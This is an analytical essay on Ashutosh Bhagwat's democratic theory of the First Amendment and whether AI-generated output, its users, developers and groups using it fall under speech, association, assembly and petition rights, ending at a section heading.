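# Ashutosh Bhagwat's Democratic Theory of the First Amendment and AI-Generated Speech

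## Bhagwat's theory: the First Amendment as a set of rights for self-government

Ashutosh Bhagwat, a constitutional lawyer at the University of California, Davis, argues that the U.S. First Amendment exists mainly so that citizens can govern themselves. His theory bears on AI output (text, images, audio or video produced by a generative AI system) because the Amendment protects "speech" without defining it. A judge deciding whether a chatbot's answer qualifies therefore needs some account of what the protection is for. Bhagwat's book on the theory, *Our Democratic First Amendment* (2020), has no index entry for AI, and his UC Davis School of Law faculty page lists no work with AI in its title. Applying the book to AI therefore requires inferring from what he wrote about speech in general.

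### Coverage, protection and strict scrutiny

The First Amendment opens with two clauses on religion. The rest forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", or the rights to assemble peacefully and to ask the government to correct a wrong (petitioning). Courts apply the Amendment to states and towns as well as to Congress, but not to private companies. They have also recognised a right of association, which the text does not mention.

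Coverage is the question of whether the First Amendment applies to something at all. Governments regulate what companies tell investors, punish people who solicit crimes and let consumers sue over bad product instructions. All of these involve language, but Bhagwat (2017), following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, notes in *When Speech Is Not "Speech"* that lawyers generally see no First Amendment issue in them. Protection is the later question of whether a court, applying the relevant test, will shield covered speech from a particular regulation.

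*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) shows how the test works. A town restricted signs directing people to a church service more tightly than political or ideological signs. Signs are speech, so the First Amendment clearly covered them. The Supreme Court held that any law that sorts speech by content on its face faces strict scrutiny, even if the government did not intend to censor. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The town lost, as governments nearly always do when strict scrutiny applies in free speech cases. Bhagwat found one clear modern exception, on national security, and perhaps a second, on judicial elections.

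Coverage can therefore decide whether a law survives. A law singling out chatbots' answers about elections would probably fail if AI output is speech, but would face no First Amendment test if it is not. Bhagwat thinks the Court has made this problem worse by treating nearly all communication as speech, while refusing since 2010 to recognise new unprotected categories that lack a long history. In 2011 it held that video games are speech and came close to saying the same of the sale of data. He concludes that judges need a theory to decide what the First Amendment covers, and that democratic self-government is the only plausible basis for one.

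### The argument for a democratic First Amendment

Bhagwat starts from the rights that appear alongside speech in the First Amendment. George Mason of Virginia, who refused to sign the Constitution because it had no bill of rights, circulated a draft of one among his friends in the states. Assembly and petition were in its fifteenth proposal, speech and press in its sixteenth, and religion in its twentieth. James Madison borrowed heavily from Mason for the amendments he put to Congress in 1789, and also gave religion its own sentence. The Senate joined it to the other rights that September, without explanation, a few weeks before Congress adopted the Amendment. In the introduction to *Our Democratic First Amendment*, Bhagwat infers that the guarantee of religious exercise protects individual conscience, while the rest of the Amendment is about democracy.

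Bhagwat also argues from punctuation that speech, press, assembly and petition belong together, but this argument is weaker than he suggests. As he prints the text in the book, a semicolon separates religion from the other rights, which are separated from each other only by commas. But the text in his 2017 article, like the standard version, has a second semicolon after "press", separating speech and press from assembly and petition. Madison's draft also put these two pairs in separate sentences, though Congress had merged them by late July. The drafting record is good evidence that religion stands alone, but weaker evidence that the other rights form a single family.

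Bhagwat groups these rights together because people exercise them collectively and for political ends. He argues that Americans of the 1780s thought of rights mainly as belonging to the people as a whole, as a defence against distant and potentially tyrannical rulers, and only secondarily as guarantees of individual autonomy. In his account, press freedom exists to keep the people informed about what their government does, rather than to protect the freedom of printers. Assembly takes more than one person, and most significant petitions of the period came from groups. On this view, speech looks like a purely individual liberty only because modern lawyers read the speech clause separately from the clauses around it.

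The argument relies heavily on that last step because there is little direct evidence to supplement it. In the book's first chapter, *Freedom of Speech and of the Press*, Bhagwat (2020) accepts that most early conflicts were about the press and that freedom of speech played a very limited role in early history.

The biggest of those conflicts was over the Sedition Act of 1798, which, according to RealClearBooks' *Who Gets to Speak Freely?* (2019), criminalised almost any criticism of the federal government. President John Adams's Federalist Party used it to jail its Republican opponents, the followers of Jefferson and Madison. The two parties had already fought over the Democratic-Republican Societies, political clubs that criticised Federalist policy. In the book's fourth chapter, *Cognate Rights and Democratic Citizenship* (2020), Bhagwat argues that these battles taught the Republicans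 that popular sovereignty required citizens to take a much more active role in dealing with the officials they elect. The Federalists preferred a more hierarchical arrangement. In *The Democratic First Amendment*, Bhagwat (2016) describes their ideal as a passive citizenship "limited to biennial voting". He reads the Amendment as adopting the Jeffersonian alternative, in which people form opinions jointly, through assemblies and associations, and challenge their representatives between elections.

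Not all historians read 1798 this way. Campbell, in *The Invention of First Amendment Federalism*, argues that the Republicans' main objection to the Sedition Act was new, although they presented it as old. In his account, they turned a provision about rights into a rule about federal power, under which Congress had no authority to restrict expression. If Campbell is right, the quarrel had more to do with which government could punish critics than most scholars have assumed. Also, the states ratified the Amendment in 1791, and on Bhagwat's own telling the Republicans worked out their model of citizenship only after that. His history seems to me more convincing as an account of how Americans came to understand the Amendment than of what its ratifiers had in mind.

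Bhagwat argues that modern courts protect freedom of speech but neglect the other rights. The Supreme Court gives the press no rights that other speakers lack, and it treats the petition clause as largely duplicating the speech clause. It has not relied on the assembly clause since at least 1983. When it reviewed Chicago's permit requirement for park gatherings of more than fifty people in 2002, it discussed only free speech. *A Right of Peaceable Assembly*, a recent article in the *Columbia Law Review*, also argues that people who gather in the United States are "functionally left without a constitutional right to assemble". Abu El Haj (2022) goes further, arguing that courts also over-protect speech in areas that the Constitution reserves for democratic decision.

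In *Judge Johnson and the Kaleidoscopic First Amendment*, Bhagwat (2020) uses two civil rights cases to argue that the speech clause cannot replace the amendment's other clauses. In one, *Adderley v. Florida* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld the trespass convictions of students who had protested on the grounds of a county jail. Bhagwat concedes that the ruling makes sense if only speech counts, since the students could have delivered the same message from across the street. But an assembly of any size needs public ground, and petitioners need to reach the official they are petitioning. If the government were free to reserve its parks for recreation and its streets for traffic, it could abolish assembly altogether.

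A year earlier, in *Williams v. Wallace*, Judge Frank Johnson had allowed civil rights marchers to walk fifty-four miles along a public highway from Selma, Alabama, to the state capital. Speech was barely at issue. The organisers met in a church congregation and worked through associations, 25,000 people joined the march, and their leaders then delivered a petition to Governor George Wallace. The national press carried the story to the people the marchers needed to reach. Bhagwat calls this the ultimate American example of "cognate" rights, a term the Supreme Court used in 1937 and 1945 for rights with a shared purpose. He thinks the marchers won because they exercised these rights together. That may be right, but Judge Johnson also stressed how enormous the wrongs against them were. One injunction on such extreme facts is weak authority for a general rule that exercising several First Amendment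 rights together strengthens their protection.

### Meiklejohn's voters and Bhagwat's citizens

The theory that free speech serves self-government predates Bhagwat. The Jack Miller Center's *Alexander Meiklejohn* credits the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn (1872–1964) as the first political theorist to base freedom of speech entirely on democracy. Meiklejohn's *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948) responded to the historian E. H. Carr, who had called "government by consent" a contradiction in terms because governing means that some people compel others. Meiklejohn replied that in a self-governing society the rulers and the ruled are the same individuals. It follows that officials are the citizens' agents, so they should not decide which ideas are too dangerous for citizens to hear.

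Meiklejohn's model was the town meeting. In a passage reprinted in USC teaching materials, residents meet to decide whether to have a school, where to put it and who should teach there. They need to hear whatever bears on the vote, and "everything worth saying should be said", as Today in Civil Liberties History's *Meiklejohn* quotes him.

The speaker's identity matters much less. Meiklejohn opened his book with an order by the Attorney General that barred certain classes of temporary foreign visitors from discussing public policy without special permission. These visitors had no vote and no part in American self-government, but Meiklejohn still objected, chiefly on behalf of the audience. He asked why Americans were not allowed to hear what these men had to say.

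Bhagwat calls the view that free speech serves self-government "surely correct insofar as it goes" but "radically incomplete", because the Court and, until recently, scholars left out the press, assembly and petition clauses. Once those clauses are included, citizens do much more than listen and vote. Bhagwat therefore defines the constitutional right of free speech as a right to communicate with others "in one's capacity as a democratic citizen".

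Neither Meiklejohn nor Bhagwat was writing about machines, but their theories can diverge when a machine produces the speech. Both count against a law that forbids chatbots to answer questions about a ballot measure. Meiklejohn's reasoning about the foreign visitors applies almost unchanged, since voters lose something they might have needed to hear. Bhagwat's theory applies because people use such answers to form opinions and argue with each other. The theories may diverge over a law against software that composes and sends messages to legislators with no person directing it. A follower of Meiklejohn would still ask whether the messages contain anything worth hearing. On Bhagwat's theory, the software is not a citizen, so it is hard to see whose participation the law restricts unless it hinders some person.

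The contrast is one of emphasis. In *Freedom of Expression and Democracy*, Bhagwat and Weinstein say political expression has two core functions, informing and legitimating. A machine can clearly help inform people. Legitimation is different if it depends, as democratic theorists usually say, on people having had their own chance to influence the laws that bind them, because a chatbot has no such stake in the laws.

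### Rival theories, and the problem of art

The other standard justifications for free speech are that it helps people discover truth and that it is part of individual autonomy. Justice Everywhere's *Intellectually Humble Free Speech Law* points out that the argument from truth is harder to make now that data suggest falsehoods travel faster and farther, on average, than corrections. Taken at face value, the argument from truth, like Meiklejohn's argument, doesn't depend on who is speaking, because a true statement is just as true when it comes from a machine.

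Autonomy theories are the more serious rival to Bhagwat's. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin grounds free speech in each person's interest in the free development and operation of her own mind, and finds it highly intuitive that the First Amendment should therefore protect private diaries. Neil Richards, a privacy scholar, makes a related case for protecting thought and reading that nobody else sees, and adds that democracy itself needs autonomous individuals. Bhagwat agrees that it does, but says that an activity isn't speech just because it can be a precursor to speech, as buying a computer can. Shiffrin's theory may well be a strong philosophical defence of free speech in the abstract, but he argues that it cannot define "speech" in a clause surrounded by collective political rights. His answer is consistent, since people who defend the legal right on democratic grounds may or may not also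 believe in a natural moral one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains. But it depends on the drafting history, and anyone who doubts that the clauses form a single set of related rights has less reason to accept it.

Critics have long asked how self-government theories can account for nonpolitical expression. Adler, in *Art's First Amendment Status* (2018), describes how hard it is to justify protecting art, which is often apolitical and irrational, under a theory based on the value of political discourse. Balkinization's *cultural democracy and first amendment* (2015) lists popular art, non-representational art and instrumental music as fully protected expression with little apparent connection to self-government, and proposes a right to take part in culture instead. The objection applies to Meiklejohn, who placed less value on expression unrelated to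 political decisions, and even more to the judge and scholar Robert Bork, who wanted to protect only speech directly about elections and public policy.

Bhagwat rejects Bork's definition. He argues that scientific knowledge, shared culture and the shaping of values are all relevant to citizenship once citizenship means more than voting, and that a state that could control what its people know and value would not really be subject to popular sovereignty. His theory also covers private conversation, because he thinks citizens work out their political and cultural values there at least as much as in public debate. Weinstein, building on Robert Post's work, reaches a similar position by different reasoning. *Participatory Democracy and Free Speech* (2011) treats books, films and the internet as settings for "public discourse" largely regardless of their subject.

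Bhagwat's reply keeps art and science protected, but it leaves the word "political" with rather little effect on what the theory covers. He excludes solitary prayer and diaries because they communicate with nobody, though he admits that they too can shape a person's values. His theory therefore protects instrumental music, which people share, but not a diary entry attacking the president, which nobody else reads. If the diarist is preparing something for an audience, Bhagwat would allow it some lesser protection.

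## Whether AI output counts as speech under the theory, and whose right it would be

Bhagwat does not appear to have said in print whether the First Amendment covers AI output. *Killing the Messenger* (2025), his book on regulating social media, has no chapter with AI in its title. He comes closest in its last chapter, *Some Ways Forward*, which discusses deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. Section 230, a federal statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A 2024 bill would have limited that shield to platforms that take reasonable steps against stalking, harassment, and intimate images posted without consent, including pornographic deepfakes. Bhagwat thinks Congress should consider the bill seriously because the harm is widespread and the bill defines its targets narrowly. He lists explicit deepfakes beside threats as examples of illegal content but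 does not ask whether it matters that software made them, so we can infer little about how he would treat a chatbot's answer to a question.

The same chapter recommends a presumption against regulations aimed at social media "or for that matter other new technologies". Two of its reasons are that officials have an incentive to suppress criticism of themselves and that legislators cannot predict how a new technology will develop. Both seem to apply to generative AI. But Bhagwat relies most on a third reason, that social media is media, so regulating it means regulating speech. People dispute whether AI output is speech, so his work on speakers, listeners and platforms is a better basis for inferring his theory's answer.

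### Two readings of the theory

The theory supports two answers, depending on whether one reads it as protecting information or participation. On the first reading, the First Amendment covers output that helps citizens understand public affairs and culture, whatever produced it. On the second, the right belongs to people who take part in self-government, and the Amendment covers AI output only when restricting the output also restricts one of those people.

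Bhagwat's definition of free speech favours the participation reading, because it describes a right of citizens and an AI model is not a citizen. His reasons for protecting science and culture favour the opposite reading, because a government that could dictate chatbots' answers would have some control over what people know, even if nobody counts as the speaker.

Salib (2024), in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a generative model produces text. The model has no rights, and its developers built it to produce almost any statement, including many that they have never considered or would reject. He therefore thinks its answers are no more their speech than a child's remarks are her parents' speech. If Salib is right, AI output is not covered as anyone's speech, and the only protection left is whatever the law gives to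 listening.

### The user who writes the prompt

A resident who asks a chatbot to draft a letter against a zoning plan, corrects the draft and sends it to a newspaper is speaking as a citizen, and the letter is hers on either reading. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the free speech group FIRE, argues more generally that the First Amendment protects speech made or modified with AI just as it protects speech made without it. Bhagwat's theory would probably cover the drafting as well, since he allows some lesser protection for material that a person is preparing for an audience.

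This argument is much weaker when the user only reads the answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the outputs of today's systems are best understood as their users' protected speech. Salib replies that a chatbot's answer is no more the asker's speech than a human's answer would be. Bhagwat's theory fits Salib's view better, because someone who questions a chatbot only for her own use isn't communicating with another person. Her side of the exchange resembles the diary that Bhagwat leaves outside the First Amendment.

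Other users choose a goal and leave the words to the software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist known for seeking copyright in AI-made art, tells a system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, writes the posts and decides where to publish them. In this hypothetical, a state then bans autonomous AI electioneering, and Thaler sues.

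Thaler has a real claim under the participation reading, because he has chosen a political cause and is using a tool to advance it. He resembles a candidate who hires a consultant, except that the consultant is a person who also has First Amendment rights, and Thaler has neither written nor approved any particular message. A ban that applied only when no human reviewed the messages would burden his participation, but seemingly only modestly, since he could still campaign with AI's help.

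### The person who reads the answer

The Supreme Court has long recognised a listener's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it in writing. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a rule against advertising drug prices, although no pharmacist had joined the lawsuit.

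The most common argument for covering AI output rests on these cases. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, says Americans may encounter ideas "regardless of source" and judge them for themselves. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, makes the argument more cautiously. He says AI is not human, but restrictions on it may raise serious First Amendment issues when they affect human speakers or readers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), also rely mainly on users' rights to listen and speak, although they think developers may have rights too.

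AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* goes further, arguing that courts have never required human authorship. It points to corporate speech, anonymous speech and video games. But an anonymous pamphlet still has a human author, employees write a corporation's statements, and game designers create the characters that players talk to. These examples show that courts have protected speech without knowing which human was responsible for it. They don't show that courts would protect words no human chose.

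In *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* (2025), Bhagwat accepts that listeners have rights but objects to courts discussing them in isolation, because he sees speech as a joint activity of speakers and audiences. He argues that speaking without an audience is meaningless, and "so too is listening without a speaker". Taken literally, that statement would exclude a chatbot's answer if neither the model nor its developer counts as a speaker.

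The sentence shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because Bhagwat was writing about people. Part of his concern is practical, since a right to listen is of little use if nobody wants to supply the speech. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Court assumed that willing speakers existed, though pharmacists had good commercial reasons not to advertise their prices. In *Red Lion* (1969), it relied on the interests of viewers and listeners to uphold the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to give airtime to people they had attacked. The Federal Communications Commission later concluded that the doctrine had given broadcasters a powerful incentive to avoid controversial programmes. Chatbot developers are eager to supply answers, so this problem doesn't arise with chatbots. But Bhagwat also calls expression "interpersonal", which is a harder problem because a chatbot isn't a person.

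*Lamont* only partly resolves this problem. Bhagwat says foreigners almost certainly had no constitutional right to mail propaganda into the United States, but he treats the decision as the foundation of listeners' rights. A reader can therefore have a right to receive material from a sender who has no right to send it. But the senders in *Lamont* were people with views to convey, so the case leaves open whether anyone has a right to receive text that nobody meant to communicate. Salib would give readers of such text some protection, since he thinks the First Amendment applies, less stringently, to activities such as listening that make speech possible.

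Bhagwat also has reason to hesitate because asking a chatbot about a ballot measure may be only a precursor to speech, like his example of buying a computer. But unlike a law restricting computer sales, a law restricting the chatbot's answer limits which facts and opinions a person may learn. That difference matters a great deal under a theory concerned with governments manipulating public debate. The reader's claim is therefore stronger under Bhagwat's theory than his remark about listening without a speaker suggests.

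Bhagwat also proposes a right not to listen. He thinks this right should be very strong against the government in politics and art, although officials may still require airline safety announcements and workplace training. It follows that a state could not make chatbots open every political answer with the governing party's message.

For private speakers, the proposal depends on whether they are addressing the public or a particular person. People who post or protest in public may continue even if some listeners object, because others may be willing to listen, but someone addressing a particular person has no First Amendment right to continue once that person has clearly asked to be left alone. Bhagwat would therefore uphold the federal Do Not Call Registry and allow a wide range of rules on spam emails and texts. Under this rule, an AI system that keeps texting a voter after she opts out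 would get no more protection than a human volunteer, which is none, even if its messages are speech. But the voter has to object herself, so a state could not ban AI-written political texts on the assumption that nobody wants them.

### The company that builds the model

Companies' best argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts on procedural grounds, but a majority said that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expressive, even when a platform accepts most of what users post. It also said a state may not override those choices to create a better balance of opinion.

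Bhagwat argued for platforms' editorial rights in a 2021 article, and he thinks the majority was clearly correct. In *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers* (2025), he treats an editorial right as distinct from both the right to speak and the right not to speak. A platform does not write its users' posts, and readers are unlikely to attribute the posts to it, but it decides what kind of publication to offer.

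Barthold applies *Moody* to AI developers, who choose training data, set objectives for the model's behaviour and build guardrails that make it refuse some requests. The comparison has considerable merit. Bhagwat defends platforms' rights partly because they deliberately design an experience for users, and because even a rule about nudity involves an ideological choice. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse racist jokes, or to give both sides of the abortion debate, is making the same kind of choice. Bhagwat also thinks public debate benefits when Fox News and CNN can each offer a coherent product, and it might benefit in the same way from chatbots with different outlooks.

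Another part of Bhagwat's argument does not apply to chatbots. He says platforms' reliance on other people's posts strengthens their claim to editorial rights, because social media lets citizens speak to each other and form groups. A person alone with a chatbot does neither. On the participation reading, this seriously weakens the claim to editorial rights, since there is no discussion among citizens for the editor to help organise.

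It is also unclear how much of a model's output its developer chooses. In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also joined the majority, asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful. She left the question open. Her example involved a model sorting posts that people had written, and a developer is even further removed from the words when the model also writes them.

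The editorial argument is therefore more convincing for a developer's general policies than for individual answers. A law ordering developers to train chatbots to support the state's foreign policy would override an expressive choice that somebody made. A lawsuit over one false sentence may not override such a choice, because nobody at the company chose or saw the sentence.

Bhagwat also suggests that a platform's right to include content deserves more protection than its right to exclude it. He would let a state require platforms to display polling-place hours near an election, because the information is factual and the burden is small, but he would not let it require a message encouraging people to vote. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, if the notice is accurate and short and the company can say that the government requires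 it. A law banning chatbots from discussing a lawful topic would be much harder to defend.

### Instructions and other details

Salib worries about whether the First Amendment covers AI output because federal lawmakers have proposed safety rules for generative AI, and the consequences could be dire if the First Amendment blocks them. He notes that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig expects ordinary doctrine, applied unthinkingly, to protect AI output, and that Lessig sees this as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

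Bhagwat's theory may allow more room for safety rules than current law does. In *Details* (2012), he argued that the protection of specific facts should depend on how much they contribute to self-government. A chatbot's explanation of why chemical weapons treaties fail would be valuable to citizens. Its step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent would add very little to that debate, so a legislature could restrict the instructions without restricting the explanation. However, Bhagwat also counts scientific knowledge as relevant to citizenship. Courts would therefore have to separate useful chemistry from dangerous detail, with only rough guidance from his theory.

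### A law against criticising the governor

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to criticise its governor. On the information reading, the law is almost certainly unconstitutional, because it keeps one side of a political argument from citizens. Bhagwat considers a similar law for social media in *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (2025). He says Congress surely could not remove Section 230's protection only from posts that criticise Democratic officials. He adds that a government may not use private companies to censor what the Constitution forbids it to censor itself.

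The participation reading usually gives the same result. The law would stop a resident from using a chatbot to draft an article against the governor, and it would override the developer's decision to allow political criticism.

But a careful legislature could exempt anything that a person edits and publishes, and ban only answers that users read in private. On a strict participation reading, the user is not speaking and the model is not a citizen, so the only remaining objection to the ban is the developer's uncertain editorial right. A governor could then suppress criticism in a source that voters consult every day, which is the kind of abuse Bhagwat thinks constitutional protection for speech exists to prevent. This is the best reason to reject the strict version. To stay consistent with the rest of his theory, the participation reading has to treat readers as participants too.

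Even if the First Amendment covers AI output, some laws about chatbots would be more suspect than others. Sunstein separates restrictions on a viewpoint, restrictions on a subject and restrictions that ignore content. A ban on criticising the governor restricts a viewpoint, which is the most suspect kind. A ban on discussing any state official would treat all opinions alike, but it would still face strict scrutiny because it restricts a subject. An hourly limit on the number of messages any automated account may send would face an easier test because it ignores content.

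### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the service's role-playing chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, relying largely on its users' right to receive speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights. She said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't. Her decision bound no other court. She also allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury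 or appeals court resolved the question.

Bhagwat's general views support letting much of a case like Garcia's proceed. He says tort law should apply to social media companies as it does to everyone else, including when a product's design causes harm. That would include claims over missing age checks or warnings. Claims about what a chatbot wrote are harder to support because his theory covers fiction and private conversation. The right to be left alone that he recognizes would not help Garcia, because her son wanted to talk. Under the information reading, a court would probably have to apply some First Amendment test to claims about the chatbot's words, while under the participation reading the company would need to show whose participation the lawsuit threatened.

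An AI company that claims its chatbot's answers as its own speech may strengthen its First Amendment defence but lose its defence under Section 230, which protects companies only from liability for other people's content. Bhagwat discusses a 2024 case in which TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. A federal appeals court let her mother sue, partly because *Moody* had treated a platform's curation as its own expression.

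Bhagwat prefers giving parents more control over their children's access to banning particular content. He is sympathetic to a proposed registry through which parents could keep their children off social media or set a curfew, though he doubts that parents should fully control access for those over about sixteen. A similar registry could cover companion chatbots. It would apply regardless of what a chatbot wrote, so even if the output is speech, courts would probably apply only the milder test they use for content-neutral laws.

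## Association, assembly and petition when machines take part

A listener's right is one way to cover AI output, because a person can learn from a chatbot's answer even if nobody wrote it. The rights of association, assembly and petition have no equivalent to the listener's right, because people exercise them by joining a group, gathering or asking their government for something. A chatbot can supply words for these activities, but it isn't one of the citizens taking part. Bhagwat has not applied these rights to AI, so how far they extend to it has to be inferred.

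### What the three rights protect

*Why Association?* (Bhagwat, 2024) describes assembly as a right of the people "to physically gather and discuss measures needed to advance their collective well-being". Association has the same purpose but protects lasting groups rather than occasional gatherings. In *Associational Speech* (2011), Bhagwat argues that self-government requires citizens to have access to officials as well as discussion among themselves, and that petitioning provides this access.

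Petition is the oldest of the three. It existed in England by the thirteenth century, and the English Bill of Rights of 1689 explicitly protected it. By then people were forming private associations to petition together. They could also say more in a petition than elsewhere, because prosecutors could not charge them with criminal libel for it. In the United States, opponents of slavery sent Congress petitions with huge numbers of signatures. Bhagwat's book describes how the House of Representatives responded, eventually adopting Rule 21, under which it refused even to receive the petitions.

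Madison's 1789 draft protected the people's right to assemble and consult "for their common good". Congress dropped that phrase, but Bhagwat finds no sign that it meant to change the right. A serious dispute soon arose over whether the right extended to permanent groups. The Democratic-Republican Societies elected leaders, chose their own members and typically met monthly. President Washington and his allies objected to their very existence because the societies claimed to speak for the people, and Federalists believed only elected representatives could do that. Washington also blamed the societies, unfairly in Bhagwat's opinion, for a violent 1794 tax revolt in Pennsylvania, and they disbanded.

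The societies' defenders had relied on the assembly clause, and as late as 1927 Supreme Court justices treated membership in a political organisation as connected to assembly. That changed with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), which stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership lists. The Court justified the right of association mainly by saying that groups make advocacy more effective. Bhagwat thinks this reasoning led later courts to protect groups only as a means of expression, and so to overlook most of what they do for democracy.

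### Why groups matter

Bhagwat begins his case for groups with the weakness of voting. People vote alone and at long intervals, for candidates who rarely share all their views. A group can press a single issue between elections, and politicians notice large groups because they represent many votes. Groups matter even more to people who cannot vote, who today include minors and, in many states, people convicted of felonies, and who for much of American history included women and most Black Southerners.

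Members of a group also form values by talking and doing things together. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, women's clubs taught leadership and organising to women otherwise excluded from politics, many of whom later campaigned for the vote. Bhagwat would therefore protect an environmental group that only organised hikes and clean-up days. He would not extend the right to businesses, because people take part in them as employees or shareholders rather than as citizens.

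Bhagwat uses the term "associational speech" for speech that recruits people to a group, strengthens the ties between its members or conveys its views to outsiders, including officials. He thinks protecting such speech is one of the main purposes of the speech clause. Groups increasingly use software to write these messages, which connects AI output to association.

### A tenants' group and a group of agents

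Suppose a tenants' group uses a chatbot to draft its leaflets, its appeals for new members and its letters to the city council. The members choose the cause and approve the words, so a law forbidding groups to use AI would burden their associational speech. Bhagwat's account does suggest that if software writes every speech and plans every meeting, members may get less of the practice in civic skills that the women's clubs provided. But he thinks people develop those skills best without officials' involvement, so although the group has reason to be careful, this is a poor reason for the state to step in.

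A landlord might set up two hundred AI agents with names and life stories, and present them as a residents' alliance. The agents elect a chair and issue statements against rent control. The landlord has a right to speak, but using two hundred agents does not turn one person into an association, because nobody has joined anything, formed a value or learned a skill. Washington's complaint fits this alliance, though it was unfair to the Democratic-Republican Societies, which had real members.

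If fifty real tenants then join, believing that the agents are their neighbours, they have associated with each other, and the state could not simply ban their group. But Bhagwat considers the right to choose one's fellow members essential to association, and the landlord has deceived the tenants about who those members are. A law requiring the landlord to identify the agents as AI would probably help the tenants exercise that right.

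Such a law would be hard to enforce. An official who suspects that a group has no members cannot simply demand a membership list, because *NAACP v. Alabama* protects members from that kind of exposure. A reasonable compromise would be to ask any group that claims thousands of supporters to name one person who will vouch for the figure. That would reveal much less than a full list, though it might still frighten off a small group with powerful enemies.

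### A rally that software organised

An AI system might detect anger about cuts to a bus service, pick a date, write the invitations and persuade four hundred people to gather outside city hall. This is the easiest of the three cases. In *De Jonge v. Oregon* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict a man for attending a lawful meeting merely because the Communist Party had held it. If people keep their right to assemble when the Communist Party organises the meeting, they should also keep it when software calls the rally. A city could still reasonably ask that a human take responsibility for the permit.

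Bhagwat's theory also gives some protection to organising an assembly. He says assemblies are rarely spontaneous and usually need an existing group to plan them, as the Sons of Liberty planned the Boston Tea Party. They also need publicity, since a secret protest makes no sense. A ban on AI-written invitations would therefore burden the people who might have come, even though the software has no right to assemble. But the rally has no group behind it, so once the crowd goes home, there may be no organisation to hold the council to its promises.

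Physical assembly is also hard to fake because people have to attend in person. Online meetings are easier to fake. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, warns in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) that people could use real-time AI video to impersonate participants on Zoom. Bhagwat's book discusses "virtual assemblies", but an online crowd deserves the same protection as a physical one only if it consists of people.

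### Letters that people never agreed to send

A citizen who sends a regulator a letter drafted by a chatbot is petitioning if she agrees to its message, even if she changes nothing in the draft. Thousands of people signed the antislavery petitions without composing them, and Bhagwat regards such joint petitions as the most effective use of the right to petition. A letter sent in a citizen's name without her agreement isn't her petition, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

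The largest known American example predates today's chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A nineteen-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it.

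The industry campaign relied on contractors who copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One contractor used information from a data breach. Three companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines, but the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. In internal documents, the campaign described its aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". It also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

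Generative AI makes it easier to word every fake letter differently, so that officials cannot spot a campaign by its repeated text. People still dispute whether this happened in the best-known recent case. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have placed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Most items on the district's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

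Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. The evidence suggests that some people had not consented, but five replies are too few to show how many.

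It is also unclear how much the emails mattered. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation, cites agency insiders who thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the consultant behind the campaign points out that almost forty local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened the district with a lawsuit. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many objected to the cost.

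A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, over a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. A software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the comments, and Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that an advocacy group called the Bay Area Council paid for the work. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the comments submitted in their names. Unlike the landlord's invented alliance, the Council is a real organisation, whose members include Chevron and the utility PG&E. It can give the regulator its own views, but it has no right to submit them as the views of residents who never agreed.

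### Can officials ignore what a machine sends?

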